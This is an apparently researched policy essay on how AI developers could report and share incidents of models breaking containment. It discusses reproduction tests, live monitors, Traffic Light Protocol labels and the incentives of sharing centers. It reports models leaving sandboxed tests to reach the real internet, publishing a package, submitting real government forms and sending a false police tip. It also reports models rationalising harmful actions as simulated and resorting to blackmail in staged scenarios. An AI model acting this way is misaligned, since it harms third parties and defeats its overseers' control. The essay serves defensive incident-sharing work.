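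The PyPI break-in shows that the two kinds of report can also complement each other. It left ordinary traces, including the package itself, and Anthropic gave the relevant indicators to PyPI's security team. Those indicators could help the owners of the 15 systems work out what had happened to them. They would be less useful for predicting what the same model might do in another run, since it could easily use a different package name or method of attack.

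### What could replace an indicator

An indicator lets a company find an attacker's traces in its own systems. When a model fails without an attacker, the equivalent information would let a developer find the same weakness in its own models. The incident report would need to include the conditions that triggered the failure, a test that reproduces them, and a fix that somebody has tried.

For the visa case, the conditions might be that an agent must complete a form, the practice version does not load, and the agent can access a real version. To reproduce this safely, testers could build an imitation of the government website inside a sealed network, break the practice form and count how often the model submits the imitation "real" one. They could then change one condition at a time. For example, if the model stops submitting the "real" form when the instructions mention only the practice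 site, the wording was part of the problem.

One run would prove little, because a model can behave differently each time. If it fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten runs would have about a 97% chance of showing a failure that occurs 30% of the time, but only about a 10% chance of showing one that occurs 1% of the time. Testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure. A developer that reports no failures should therefore also report how many times it ran the test.

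After the break-ins, Anthropic built a test of this kind, a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise in which the only way to get the flag was to leave the permitted area. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The original search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the search covered many models and tasks, and most of the runs probably never included the same triggering conditions. But they show why a report should describe those conditions, because a developer that knew only the overall frequency would conclude that the problem was negligible.

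In the simulated test, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. On the real internet they might behave better, or they might justify harmful actions with the same claim, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell how far the results would apply outside the simulation.

Researchers can also rerun the model from a chosen point in the original log, editing the evidence it sees to find out whether its next actions change. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its behavior. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped by itself continued the attack in most reruns.

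Finally, the report needs to describe the fix. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. That should prevent another visa application from a test, but a deployer whose product books flights or fills out forms for customers cannot do the same. A monitor that blocks harmful actions as they happen would be more useful to such a company. Anthropic checked several against the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, while the filter it uses in products such as its coding tool would have blocked two of the three. Results like these are much more useful to another company than a statement that the developer has "improved its safeguards".

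### When another developer can use the lesson

OpenAI's disclosure in July is the best evidence that one developer's failure can help another. Anthropic started its search two days after the disclosure and found its own incidents a day later. OpenAI's models had broken out through an unknown flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open, so a search for traces of OpenAI's flaw would probably have found nothing at Anthropic. The disclosure was still useful because any developer could check its own records for cases where a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. OpenAI had published the disclosure for everyone, so Anthropic could learn of it without a sharing center.

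A lesson is most likely to transfer when the cause lies in something that developers share, such as an outside partner or agent software. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments from the same partner, and any other customer of that partner would have wanted to check its own connections. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, saw both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases as failures of containment that long-established security basics could have addressed. His employer sells security, but his point is fair for this part of the problem, because a developer can close an open connection without knowing how another company trained its model.

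Training can also be a shared cause. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account and saw it behave harmfully. It then tested models from other providers in similar situations and found frontier models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, other developers should expect similar behavior, because they train on much of the same text. But the scenarios were staged, and similar behavior in two models does not prove a shared cause.

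Other lessons barely transfer between models from the same company. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized, so clearer instructions might well have helped. Mythos 5 carried on despite strong hints that it was on the real internet. It was an outlier in Anthropic's tests of reckless and biased behavior, and the company could not find a single root cause in its training. Other developers therefore cannot look for the same flaw in their own training and can only test for the behavior.

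Deployers usually cannot retrain the model, so a lesson about training data is of little use to them except as a reason to choose another version. They can change the model's instructions, permissions and monitoring. A report that covers both training and deployment would give each reader something to act on.

### How quickly a lesson goes out of date

Malware samples are often active for only a day, and the package that Mythos 5 published was on PyPI for about an hour. After PyPI removed it, companies could use its name to find machines that had already installed it, but not to prevent new infections. Anthropic didn't find the incident in its records until July 24, too late for an indicator to protect anyone. The lesson from the incident was still useful in September, when the newer models failed a simulation of it in about 30% of runs.

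Another reason to record the exact model version is that a lesson about one model may not apply to the next, but remains relevant for as long as anyone uses the old one. Anthropic says its newer models no longer show the blackmail behavior, according to Gulf News. Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, was still running in Anthropic's own tests nine months later, when it sent the false tip.

Lessons about the environment can remain useful after the original fault is gone. An operator may close an open connection within minutes, which makes the specific finding obsolete, but the same general mistake can recur with the next supplier or test. A report on that mistake should therefore stay available, unlike dead addresses in a threat feed, which only produce false alarms.

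The explanation may be the first part of the report to become outdated. Anthropic substantially revised its account of the break-ins after 41 days. A company that had read only the first version might have fixed its network and given little thought to the model. Early reports are still useful because they let others start searching, but the format has to let the author correct the stated cause later and notify everyone who received the first version. A published test can also lose value if developers train their models to pass it without removing the underlying behavior.

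### Existing formats for AI incidents

STIX, the format that many companies use for threat data, is more flexible than the visa example suggests. Version 2.1 includes an "incident" object with little more than a name and a description, and users can add extensions to it. Developers could agree on an extension for model versions, instructions and permissions. STIX could then describe a failure that involved no attacker, although software without the extension would not be able to interpret the extra fields.

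MITRE, which helped develop STIX, has run an AI Incident Sharing initiative since 2024. Contributors receive anonymized data on real-world AI incidents. The term "AI incident" is broad enough to include accidents, but the initiative grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of the techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. ATLAS is a good basis for reports on model theft or prompt injection. The visa case involved no adversary, so its most important details would have to go in the free text.

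The AI Incident Database, a public database that went online in 2020, accepts cases in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near-harm, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Its entries identify the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Researchers have added classifications of the technical failure that separate known causes from possible ones. That distinction would suit a case like the break-ins, where the explanation changed. But the database depends heavily on news coverage, which rarely includes an agent's permissions or full instructions. The police case is an exception, because Anthropic had published the relevant instructions and reporters quoted them.

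The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria covering the harm, the people affected, the AI system and its task. It does not require an attacker either. But the OECD defines an incident by actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Since the State Department processed none of the 20 applications, the visa case might count only as a hazard, even though the model clearly crossed a boundary. Such a case can easily get too little attention under a framework built around harm.

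The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to supplying a test that others can run. It records security, ethical and performance weaknesses in models and datasets. An entry can name the affected model and give the measurements that revealed the problem. AVID suits a repeatable flaw in a model better than an event that also depended on a broken web page, a set of permissions and a missing monitor.

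A developer could report the visa case properly by combining these formats, with a public entry for the event and a linked technical entry for the test and the fix. The action log would be harder to share, because it may show how a model got past a real organization's defenses, and anyone who reads it could try the same thing. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organizations, partly at their request, and left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In September, it published the full Mythos 5 record so that others could build on its analysis. In future cases, much of the useful detail will be suitable for other developers' safety teams but not for the public.

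## How the Traffic Light Protocol limits onward sharing

A developer can safely send an action log to other companies' safety teams only if those teams know the limits on sharing it further. In cybersecurity, companies usually set these limits with a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, a word or two at the top of a page or email. The label takes seconds to apply and requires no contract negotiation. But whoever shares the information chooses the label, and after an AI failure, the sharer may be the company at fault.

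### From a British scheme to an international standard

Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre established TLP in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. An international association of teams that respond to cyberattacks, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), now maintains the labels. FIRST says TLP was meant to encourage security professionals in government and industry to share more with one another.

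As the labels spread, organizations adopted conflicting definitions. *FIRST TLP v1.0* (Droz, 2016) called the protocol ambiguous, "in particular amber". Amber information was meant to stay within the recipient's organization, but Droz joked that people might take this to mean their office mates, their boss or the whole of Switzerland. FIRST published its first standard in August 2016 and a second version in August 2022, after consulting more than 50 security experts. Version 2.0 renamed WHITE as CLEAR, added AMBER+STRICT and defined the words the labels depend on.

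### What each label permits

The current text of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, one of which comes in a stricter variant:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. If someone shares it in a meeting, the people present may not tell even their own colleagues.
- TLP:AMBER may circulate within the recipient's organization and among its clients, but only to people who need it to protect the organization or its clients and prevent further harm.
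- TLP:AMBER+STRICT may circulate within the recipient's organization only.
- TLP:GREEN may circulate within the recipient's community, but not through channels open to the public.
- TLP:CLEAR has no limit apart from ordinary copyright. NIST, NSA and CISA put this label on their October 2026 guidance on control incidents.

NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol* describes a typical use of RED. The agency learns of a serious data breach that a large organization has not disclosed, and discusses it in a meeting with specific members of that organization's security team.

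FIRST defines an organization as a group with formal membership and common policies. It can be as broad as all the members of a sharing group. A community is a looser group that shares goals, practices and "informal trust relationships". Clients are people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from an organization.

CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) applies these definitions to ISACs. When a company sends an AMBER report to an ISAC, the people who run the center may pass it on to the members, but an ordinary member may not. If the report is marked AMBER+STRICT, even they need the source's permission to do so. Yet FIRST's definition seems to let a center treat its whole membership as one organization, in which case an AMBER+STRICT report could go to every member. A developer that sends a sensitive log to a center should therefore specify who may receive it.

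### The source decides

The source can add restrictions to a label. Droz gave the examples of "no commercial reuse" and sharing only within the recipient's own team. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows needs the source's explicit permission. FIRST also makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the rules.

According to CISA, people who received the same report may discuss it with each other whatever its label. They may also use an AMBER+STRICT report to protect an outside organization, as long as they don't share the report itself.

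CISA states that a TLP label is not legally binding. Nor is the label a government secrecy classification, with formal rules on storage and encryption. It also does not regulate how recipients use the information. Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* expressly put "restrictions on action" outside its scope. Version 2.0 dropped that phrase but added no rules on use. APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) criticizes TLP for addressing only the question "Who may I share this with?", and not in much detail.

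FIRST also distinguishes TLP from the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. A group can apply both. If a developer described its failure in a meeting under the Chatham House Rule and labeled the account GREEN, the other attendees could share the lesson with their community but could not name the developer.

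### One incident under five labels

If Anthropic had sent other developers a full report on the visa case, it could have divided the material like this:

| Part of the report | Possible label | Who may read it | Who would need permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unrepaired weakness in the government website | RED | Named engineers and the website's security staff | Everyone else, including the engineers' managers |
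| Full action log | AMBER+STRICT | Staff who need it at each developer that receives it | Contractors, customers and outside evaluators |
| Triggering conditions | AMBER | The same staff, plus clients whose agents fill out forms | Companies that are neither recipients nor their clients |
| Test on an imitation website | GREEN, with the community defined as AI developers, deployers and evaluators | Anyone in that community | Journalists and the general public |
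| Summary of the event and the fix | CLEAR | Anyone | Nobody |

RED would protect the log better but make it almost useless, because an engineer who received it could not show it to the colleague who searches the company's test records. AMBER+STRICT would let the engineer share the log with that colleague, but not with anyone outside the company. If a contractor builds the company's practice web pages, the engineer can ask the contractor to repair them but cannot show them the log that explains why. Contractors may need the details most when they built the test environment, as in Anthropic's break-ins.

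All five parts can go in a single document, because CISA lets authors mark where each label begins and ends. FIRST's *Webinars and Online Training* page similarly gives public descriptions of talks whose recordings are labeled AMBER and require a member login.

An author who divides a report in this way has to check what a reader could learn by combining the less restricted parts. For example, if the triggering conditions mention a government form, a reader could compare them with the public summary and work out which website the log concerns.

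### Safety researchers and the default community

The table defines the GREEN community because the default is a poor fit for AI incident data. If the source doesn't define the community, FIRST tells recipients to assume the "cybersecurity/defense community". That clearly includes a security company with no interest in AI agents, but it might not include an academic who studies why models misbehave, or a psychiatrist who studies chatbots and delusions. It is unclear whether it includes an evaluation group such as METR, which examines whether AI systems are dangerous but does not mainly defend computer networks.

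The default is also broad, since a community can include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country. A developer that labeled a test GREEN without thinking could make it available to thousands of strangers. The people best placed to use the test could still be unsure whether they may read it.

A source can fix this by adding a sentence that lists who may receive the information, and CISA recommends doing so whenever the source worries that GREEN information might be shared too widely. But the source has to remember to add it each time and know the field well enough to list the right readers. An AI sharing center could instead write a standard definition of the permitted readers into its rules.

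### Contractors and clients

Organizations still disagree about who may see an AMBER report, even though FIRST wrote its standard to settle such questions. If a company wants to show an AMBER report it received to the outside firm that handles its security, CISA's guide requires the source's permission. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* allows sharing if the firm has a contractual duty to protect the information. ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions*, which explains how France's national cybersecurity agency marks its own reports, allows sharing with any type of contractor, but only to protect the company that received the report. FS-ISAC's version also still uses WHITE and does not mention clients under AMBER.

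The word "clients" is harder to interpret in AI. Most people who use a chatbot do not receive cybersecurity services from its developer, so a strict reading of FIRST's definition would exclude them. But version 1.0 used the phrase "clients or customers", and a developer that monitors a hosted model and blocks harmful actions could reasonably claim to protect its customers' security. On that reading, a developer that received an AMBER report might have millions of clients. The need-to-know condition narrows the group, though perhaps not by much if the weakness is in a widely used product.

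CISA warns that if clients could pass AMBER information to their own service providers under the same label, those providers could tell their other clients, and AMBER would in effect become GREEN. CISA therefore advises government agencies to relabel AMBER information as AMBER+STRICT when passing it to their clients.

AMBER+STRICT keeps a warning within the organization that receives it, which may be too restrictive for AI products. For example, a developer might warn a software company that builds agents on its model and sells them to hospitals. The software company could change its own product but could not forward the warning to the hospitals, which control what the agents may access. It would have to ask the original source for permission, unless the source had foreseen the problem and permitted forwarding in advance.

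### Victims outside the group

A label restricts what the recipients of a report can share, but not what its source can share. Anthropic could have told US officials about the visa applications no matter how it had labeled a report to other developers. The label becomes a problem when a recipient recognizes a victim whom the source has not yet told.

If another developer had received a RED report on the false murder tip before Anthropic told the police, its staff could not have warned the police without permission. They could only have urged Anthropic to hurry. NIST, NSA and CISA list coordination with affected parties as a key practice, but a RED label alone makes no exception for it.

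Strict secrecy can be reasonable during an attack, when an early warning might leak and alert the intruder. After a control incident, there is usually no intruder to alert. If the source still has a reason to delay sharing, such as a weakness that others could exploit, it should have to state that reason.

### Duties to report

CISA's guide states directly that a label does not override the law. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits the government to following the markings "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". A company with a legal duty to report an incident therefore cannot refuse because someone else labeled the details RED.

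FIRST does not intend Traffic Light Protocol labels to affect freedom of information laws. If a developer sends an agency a report marked AMBER, officials can see from the marking how the developer wants it shared, but only a statute can exempt the report from a public records request. Companies that mistake the label for legal protection may share more than they would have otherwise, or stop sharing once they discover the mistake.

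### Failures that stay restricted

TLP labels have no expiry date. A source can keep a report RED forever, and a recipient who thinks the danger has passed can only ask the source for permission to share it. FIRST provides no way to appeal if the source refuses.

FIRST's standard also lets sources use RED or AMBER when disclosure would put the "privacy, reputation, or operations" of the organizations involved at risk. Protecting reputation is reasonable for the victim of a burglary or a hack, since publicity would hurt someone who did nothing wrong. But when a developer's agent has caused harm, the developer's customers may have a strong interest in the facts that would damage its reputation. The developer could restrict the report solely to protect its reputation and still comply fully with the standard.

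The best argument for this arrangement is that the developer might otherwise tell nobody. A restricted report still lets other developers search their own systems, and OpenAI's disclosure in July showed how quickly such a search can find something. The argument is weaker if a developer that would have published its findings now shares them only with a small group and considers that enough.

A sharing group could limit the problem by agreeing in advance on time limits for restrictions. For example, reports about a member's own failure might move from AMBER to GREEN after 90 days unless the member gave a specific reason for delay. A limit that is too short would discourage members from reporting. The right length probably differs between an unrepaired flaw and an embarrassing but harmless mistake.

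### Rules about use

Two supplements to TLP further define what recipients may do. One, the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), uses the same colors to limit actions instead of readers. A PAP color shows how much risk a source will accept that an attacker notices the defenders' work (Kamienski, 2022, *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition*). If a company suddenly blocks a server, for instance, the attacker learns that someone has found it.

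ANSSI uses both sets of labels and describes in detail what each PAP color permits:

| Action | CLEAR | GREEN | AMBER | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the information on a separate investigation network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for it on the company's working systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block the address it names | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Submit it to an online analysis service that may share it | Yes | Yes | No | No |

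A report can have strict limits on sharing and looser limits on use, or the reverse. If an address is marked TLP:RED and PAP:AMBER, only the named recipients may know it, but they may search all their infrastructure for it.

PAP loses most of its purpose when there is no attacker to alert. In the visa case, nobody would have noticed and changed tactics if another developer had repaired its practice forms. Some restrictions on action would still make sense, such as a ban on rerunning the test against the real government website, but PAP has no color for them.

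The second supplement comes from FIRST itself and is much more adaptable. *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) sets out a machine-readable policy that a source can attach to shared data. The Information Exchange Policy (IEP) includes a TLP label and separate instructions on whether recipients must encrypt the data when they pass it on, what actions they may take, whether they may name the source and whether they may resell the data.

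Two of the fields would help with AI incidents. One lets recipients notify affected parties even when the label is RED, but only about the part that concerns them. With that permission, another developer could have told the police about the false tip. The framework's explanation of this case contradicts itself, because the heading limits RED information to the original recipient and the affected organization, while the text underneath also allows the recipient's colleagues to see it.

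The other useful field is an end date. A source can attach one policy that keeps a report restricted until a certain day and a second that allows wider sharing afterward. If the two policies overlap, recipients must apply a default that labels the data RED and forbids them to notify anyone. If the source gives no end date, the policy lasts forever.

IEP is not a legal agreement either, although a policy can link to one. It predates version 2.0 of TLP and does not include a value for AMBER+STRICT. A developer could set most of the terms for a visa report in IEP, but would still need to state in ordinary text that the community includes safety researchers.

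### Labeled text in AI tools

FIRST's standard does not mention AI tools, but many people who handle labeled reports use them. According to SANS, a security training organization, 45% of organizations use AI in their threat-intelligence programs, mostly to summarize data and write reports.

If an analyst pastes an AMBER report into a commercial chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot receives it. This would appear to break the label, because CISA's guide requires permission to share AMBER information with outside service providers. AMBER seems to allow the analyst to use a model that runs on their own company's computers, since no outsider is involved. RED is harder to apply because it reserves information for the "eyes and ears" of individuals. An assistant that summarizes someone's inbox would process a RED email along with the rest, and might later use it to answer a colleague's question.

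Some organizations have written their own rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), forbids its staff and contractors from entering information marked AMBER, AMBER+STRICT or RED into AI tools, with an exception for sensitive information in models that the European Commission runs internally. The ban does not cover GREEN, but under a separate rule staff should avoid entering material that is neither their own nor public, which would include most GREEN reports from other organizations.

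WaterISAC, the sharing center for water utilities, is similarly strict. Its *Responsible and Cautious AI Use Policy* (2026) prohibits using sensitive information to "train, prompt, or refine" AI tools, keeps messages between members out of AI systems, and bars AI note-takers from WaterISAC meetings. The center's managing director or chief executive can approve exceptions.

Governments have separate rules for their own secrets. In March 2026 the US Information Security Oversight Office issued a notice, ISOO (2026), on the use of AI with classified information and "controlled unclassified information", a category of sensitive federal material. A TLP label does not by itself put a company's incident report in either category.

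A complete ban would hinder AI developers. Anthropic relied on Claude to search its old test records because the job was far too big for its staff. Under ENISA's general rule, another developer that received an AMBER log could not give it to its own model as an example of what to look for. An exception for models the recipient controls would allow this without sending the log to another company.

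Training a model on restricted information is a bigger risk than a single search. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a developer that trained one on a restricted log might expose parts of the log to customers outside the permitted audience. The source would have little chance of noticing.

On the other hand, a developer might want to train on examples of a failure to stop its own model from repeating it. The source has to decide whether to allow this, but it can't express that decision with a TLP or PAP color. A source can use IEP to forbid recipients from reselling data unmodified, but IEP expressly allows them to sell new information they derive from it.

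A source could add "no training" to the label, but FIRST requires recipients to obey only additional restrictions on sharing, and a recipient could object that training is use rather than sharing. Droz's "no commercial reuse" shows that FIRST's experts have read the power to add restrictions more broadly. Even so, companies with valuable models at stake would be wise to put the training ban in a signed agreement.

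### Broken and misread labels

In August 2025, Hendrik Adrian of the Japanese security company LAC gave a FIRST webinar on what should happen when someone violates a TLP label. He pointed out that neither TLP 2.0 nor its new collection of use cases includes an accountability process. Organizations handle violations case by case. Adrian recommended combining TLP with ISO/IEC 27010, an international standard that includes accountability mechanisms, and writing a playbook so that groups would treat accusations fairly. The published summary includes no figures on how often people violate labels, and groups that share information privately have little reason to publicize their leaks, so the true rate could be low or high.

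Honest mistakes are easier to foresee. Under CISA's guide, listeners should treat a spoken remark as CLEAR if the speaker gives no label. REN-ISAC (2023), the center for research and education networks, treats everything its members share as AMBER by default, and everything on one of its mailing lists as RED. Someone used to CISA's rule could publicly repeat an unlabeled remark from a REN-ISAC meeting without realizing it was restricted. Many safety researchers in an AI center would be new to the labels.

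Software can also leak information without anyone deciding to share it. A user of the sharing platform MISP asked its developers to disable automatic lookups when someone hovers over items marked PAP:RED, because some of the lookup services are external. FIRST leaves the use of TLP in automated systems to their designers, so a label protects a machine-readable report only if the receiving software enforces it.

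SANS found that 55% of organizations have no legally reviewed process for sharing threat intelligence, and their staff may have to interpret the Traffic Light Protocol's labels on their own. A center can give them firmer guidance by writing its own version of the protocol into its membership rules. FS-ISAC has done this, so it can treat a leak as a breach of those rules.

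## Who belongs to a sharing group and why members report

A center can enforce its labels only against people who have accepted its rules, so it has to control who joins. Joining an ISAC and reporting to it are both generally voluntary, so the center also has to give members a reason to report. The reasons that persuade a company to report a break-in may not persuade a developer to report an incident involving its own model.

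### Admission, dues and expulsion

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, limit full membership to regulated financial firms and the industry's trade associations. FS-ISAC vets each applicant, and members must report immediately when an employee with a login leaves. Companies that sell security products can take part as "vendors" but cannot use the members' chat platform or alerts app.

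The rules also bar regulators from these channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. A bank would probably say less about its weaknesses in front of an agency that could fine it. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, CERES, whose subscribers do not become members of FS-ISAC. The center does not share a member's information with its government partners unless that member explicitly permits it.

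Dues usually rise with a member's size. FS-ISAC bases them on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges by criteria such as assets and revenue. Health-ISAC, the center for the health sector, gives all members the same benefits but charges $2,400 a year to organizations with less than $100 million in revenue and $95,000 to those with more than $100 billion.

FS-ISAC also limits some groups to certain members. Security chiefs from firms in the upper membership tiers meet every month in what FS-ISAC calls a confidential and trusted setting. Any member can volunteer for the regional committees that set the threat level, but FS-ISAC considers how much volunteers have shared before accepting them, which makes a seat a modest reward for reporting. News copied from the public internet does not count as a submission unless the member can connect it to events at its own firm.

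Penalties for leaks are vaguer. Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms & Conditions* require members to obey the Traffic Light Protocol to remain in "good standing", but specify no penalty for those that don't. Unauthorized use of the center's logo, by contrast, results in immediate termination without a refund. FS-ISAC expressly threatens expulsion for breaches of its antitrust guidelines. It also holds former members to the sharing labels. Because it sends disputes to confidential arbitration, it could punish a leak without outsiders hearing of it.

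Health-ISAC also caps a member's total liability at the fees that member paid in the past 12 months, which is at most $95,000 at the published rates. That may be adequate for a leaked server address, but it would do little to compensate a developer whose leaked action log showed thousands of people how to get a model past its safeguards.

### The Multi-State ISAC without federal money

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, with federal support that began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026). Membership was free for two decades.

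On March 6, 2025, the federal government canceled funding for ten categories of MS-ISAC's work, including threat analysis and incident response. The remaining support ended on September 30, and MS-ISAC began to depend on membership fees, as the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* explains. Membership fell by roughly 70%, from 18,574 on the day MS-ISAC lost its federal funding to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Only 21 states remained, and more than half of the remaining organizations belonged because their state paid for all its localities.

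Membership fell for several reasons, so these figures don't show that 70% of members thought the service worthless. Kentucky decided that membership was not an effective return on investment, but Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Many governments had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived, and thousands of localities neither paid nor canceled. The earlier total was also a poor measure of demand, because membership was free.

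The center's data collection shrank much less than its membership. It still collects data from about 400,000 security programs on members' devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, which are slight declines according to Cybersecurity Dive. This may be because most of the departing members had contributed little, or because the center had only recently begun to disconnect those who hadn't paid.

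The federal government has been inconsistent about helping them. Senator Mark Warner proposed restoring funding for a cyber information-sharing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). The Federal Emergency Management Agency told governments not to spend cybersecurity grants on membership fees that include services (SC Media, 2026, *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding*). The agency now appears to have changed its position, judging by the title of an undated press release from the Center for Internet Security, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

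Non-members can read the center's finished threat reports for free about two weeks after members do, once staff have removed the restricted parts. Outsiders would lose less from a similar delay at an AI center, because a test for a flaw in an AI model stays useful longer than an attacker's address.

### Free-riding and reciprocity

Consider a hypothetical center with eight members. A report costs its author 5 units and saves each of the other seven members 2 units. The group gains 14 for 5, but the author gains nothing and is 5 units worse off. The result for each member depends on what the others do:

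| Who reports | Result for a member that reports | Result for a member that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| One member | −5 | 2 |
| Seven members | 7 | 14 |
| All eight | 9 | – |

Everyone does better if all eight members report than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, any single member can save 5 units by staying silent, which is called free-riding.

Reciprocity can solve the problem. A member that reports gains overall if its report persuades at least three other members to file reports they would otherwise have withheld, since three reports save it 6 units. Reporting can also be worthwhile if members interact repeatedly and all stop sharing once anyone withholds a report. A silent member then saves 5 units now but loses 9 in every later round. If *q* is the probability that the arrangement continues from one round to the next, reporting is worthwhile when 9*q*/(1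 − *q*) is at least 5, so *q* must be at least 5/14, or about 36%.

The threat of retaliation works only if other members notice that someone has failed to report, and they usually can't see an incident that a member has hidden. FS-ISAC also removes the author's name from alerts unless the author agrees to be named, so ordinary members may not know who contributes. FS-ISAC staff can track contributions, which makes rewards such as committee seats more practical than retaliation by other members.

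Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that free-riding can stop sharing even when a report costs nothing to prepare. In their model, two firms, *i* and *j*, choose how much to spend on security, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ. Firm *j* shares a fraction θⱼ of the benefit of its spending with firm *i*. Firm *i*'s chance of a breach, *P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, θⱼ*x*ⱼ), falls as either *x*ᵢ or θⱼ*x*ⱼ rises. Each firm minimizes *P*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ is the loss from a breach.

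If the center could force both firms to share, both would benefit. In the simplest version of the model, a partner's shared spending directly replaces a firm's own. Suppose each firm would spend 10 units alone and must now share half. Each then spends about 6.7 units and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from its partner, so both have the same protection for a third less money. In other versions, firms cut their own spending so far that breaches become slightly more likely, but total expected costs still fall.

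Gordon and his co-authors conclude that when the firms can choose how much to share, neither shares anything. If one firm shares more, its partner spends less on its own security and so has less to share in return. AI developers might likewise run fewer of their own tests if they expected to hear about everyone else's.

Little data on real behavior existed at the time, but Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and under 10% said it notified an ISAC. They propose charging each member for the other members' actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared and invested optimally. Each firm would then care about its partners' breaches as much as its own. But the center would have to verify every loss and know every member's risks, which seems unrealistic.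 Reducing a member's fees when it contributes would be simpler, though members might submit many trivial reports.

### When members compete

In that model a firm neither gains nor loses customers when its partner suffers a breach. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, instead modeled two competitors that choose how much to invest and share, then set their prices. Sharing risks a leak that would drive some of a firm's customers to its rival. Security companies were familiar with this risk. In January 2003 one of them accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, of passing the company's information to potential competitors, and it eventually cut ties with CERT.

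Gal-Or and Ghose also assumed that sharing has a benefit, because customers trust a firm's security more when they know its rival is sharing information with it. Under that assumption, more sharing by one firm encourages the other to share and invest more as well. Larger firms share more. Firms whose products are close substitutes also share more, because sharing softens their price competition. When one firm's report makes its rival more attractive to customers, the rival can raise its price, and then the first firm can too, which customers may not welcome.

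If sharing by one firm instead reduces demand for the other's product, the model predicts that neither firm shares. For AI developers, sharing could raise or lower demand. A company choosing an AI agent might have more confidence in developers that compare their failures. Or it might put off using agents because it learns that every developer's agents sometimes break their limits.

### Reporting as a victim and as the source

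A bank that reports a break-in describes itself as the victim of a crime, while a developer that reports its model's misbehavior describes a defect in its own product. The difference is partly one of degree, because hacked companies also face lawsuits and bad publicity, often for good reason. Gordon and his co-authors cite evidence that some breaches significantly reduce a company's market value. But the bank can point to an intruder, and its customers didn't choose it for its network security, whereas the developer's customers are paying for the model that failed.

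A report can add to the developer's legal liability, for instance by showing that the developer knew of a defect and kept selling the model. It can damage the developer's reputation even when the incident did little harm, as with the false murder tip. A useful report also reveals the agent's instructions, the design of the monitors and how often the model fails, which a competitor could use in its own product or quote to a customer.

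Suppose, with invented figures, that these costs apply in the eight-member center:

| Cost of a report | Victim of an attack | Developer at fault | What could lower the developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing it | 5 | 5 | Help from the center's analysts |
| Liability | 0 | 4 | Legal protection for reports |
| Reputation | 0 | 3 | Confidentiality and de-identification |
| Help to rivals | 0 | 3 | Limits on how recipients use it |
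| **Total** | **5** | **15** | |

The other members still gain 14 units in total from each report. But if all eight members are developers at fault and all eight report, each loses 15 units and gains only 14, so reciprocity is no longer enough to make reporting worthwhile, as it was for the victims. The reports could still benefit society overall, because some of the 15 units are compensation to people the model harmed or sales that move to a competitor, and the 14 units leave out any benefit to the public.

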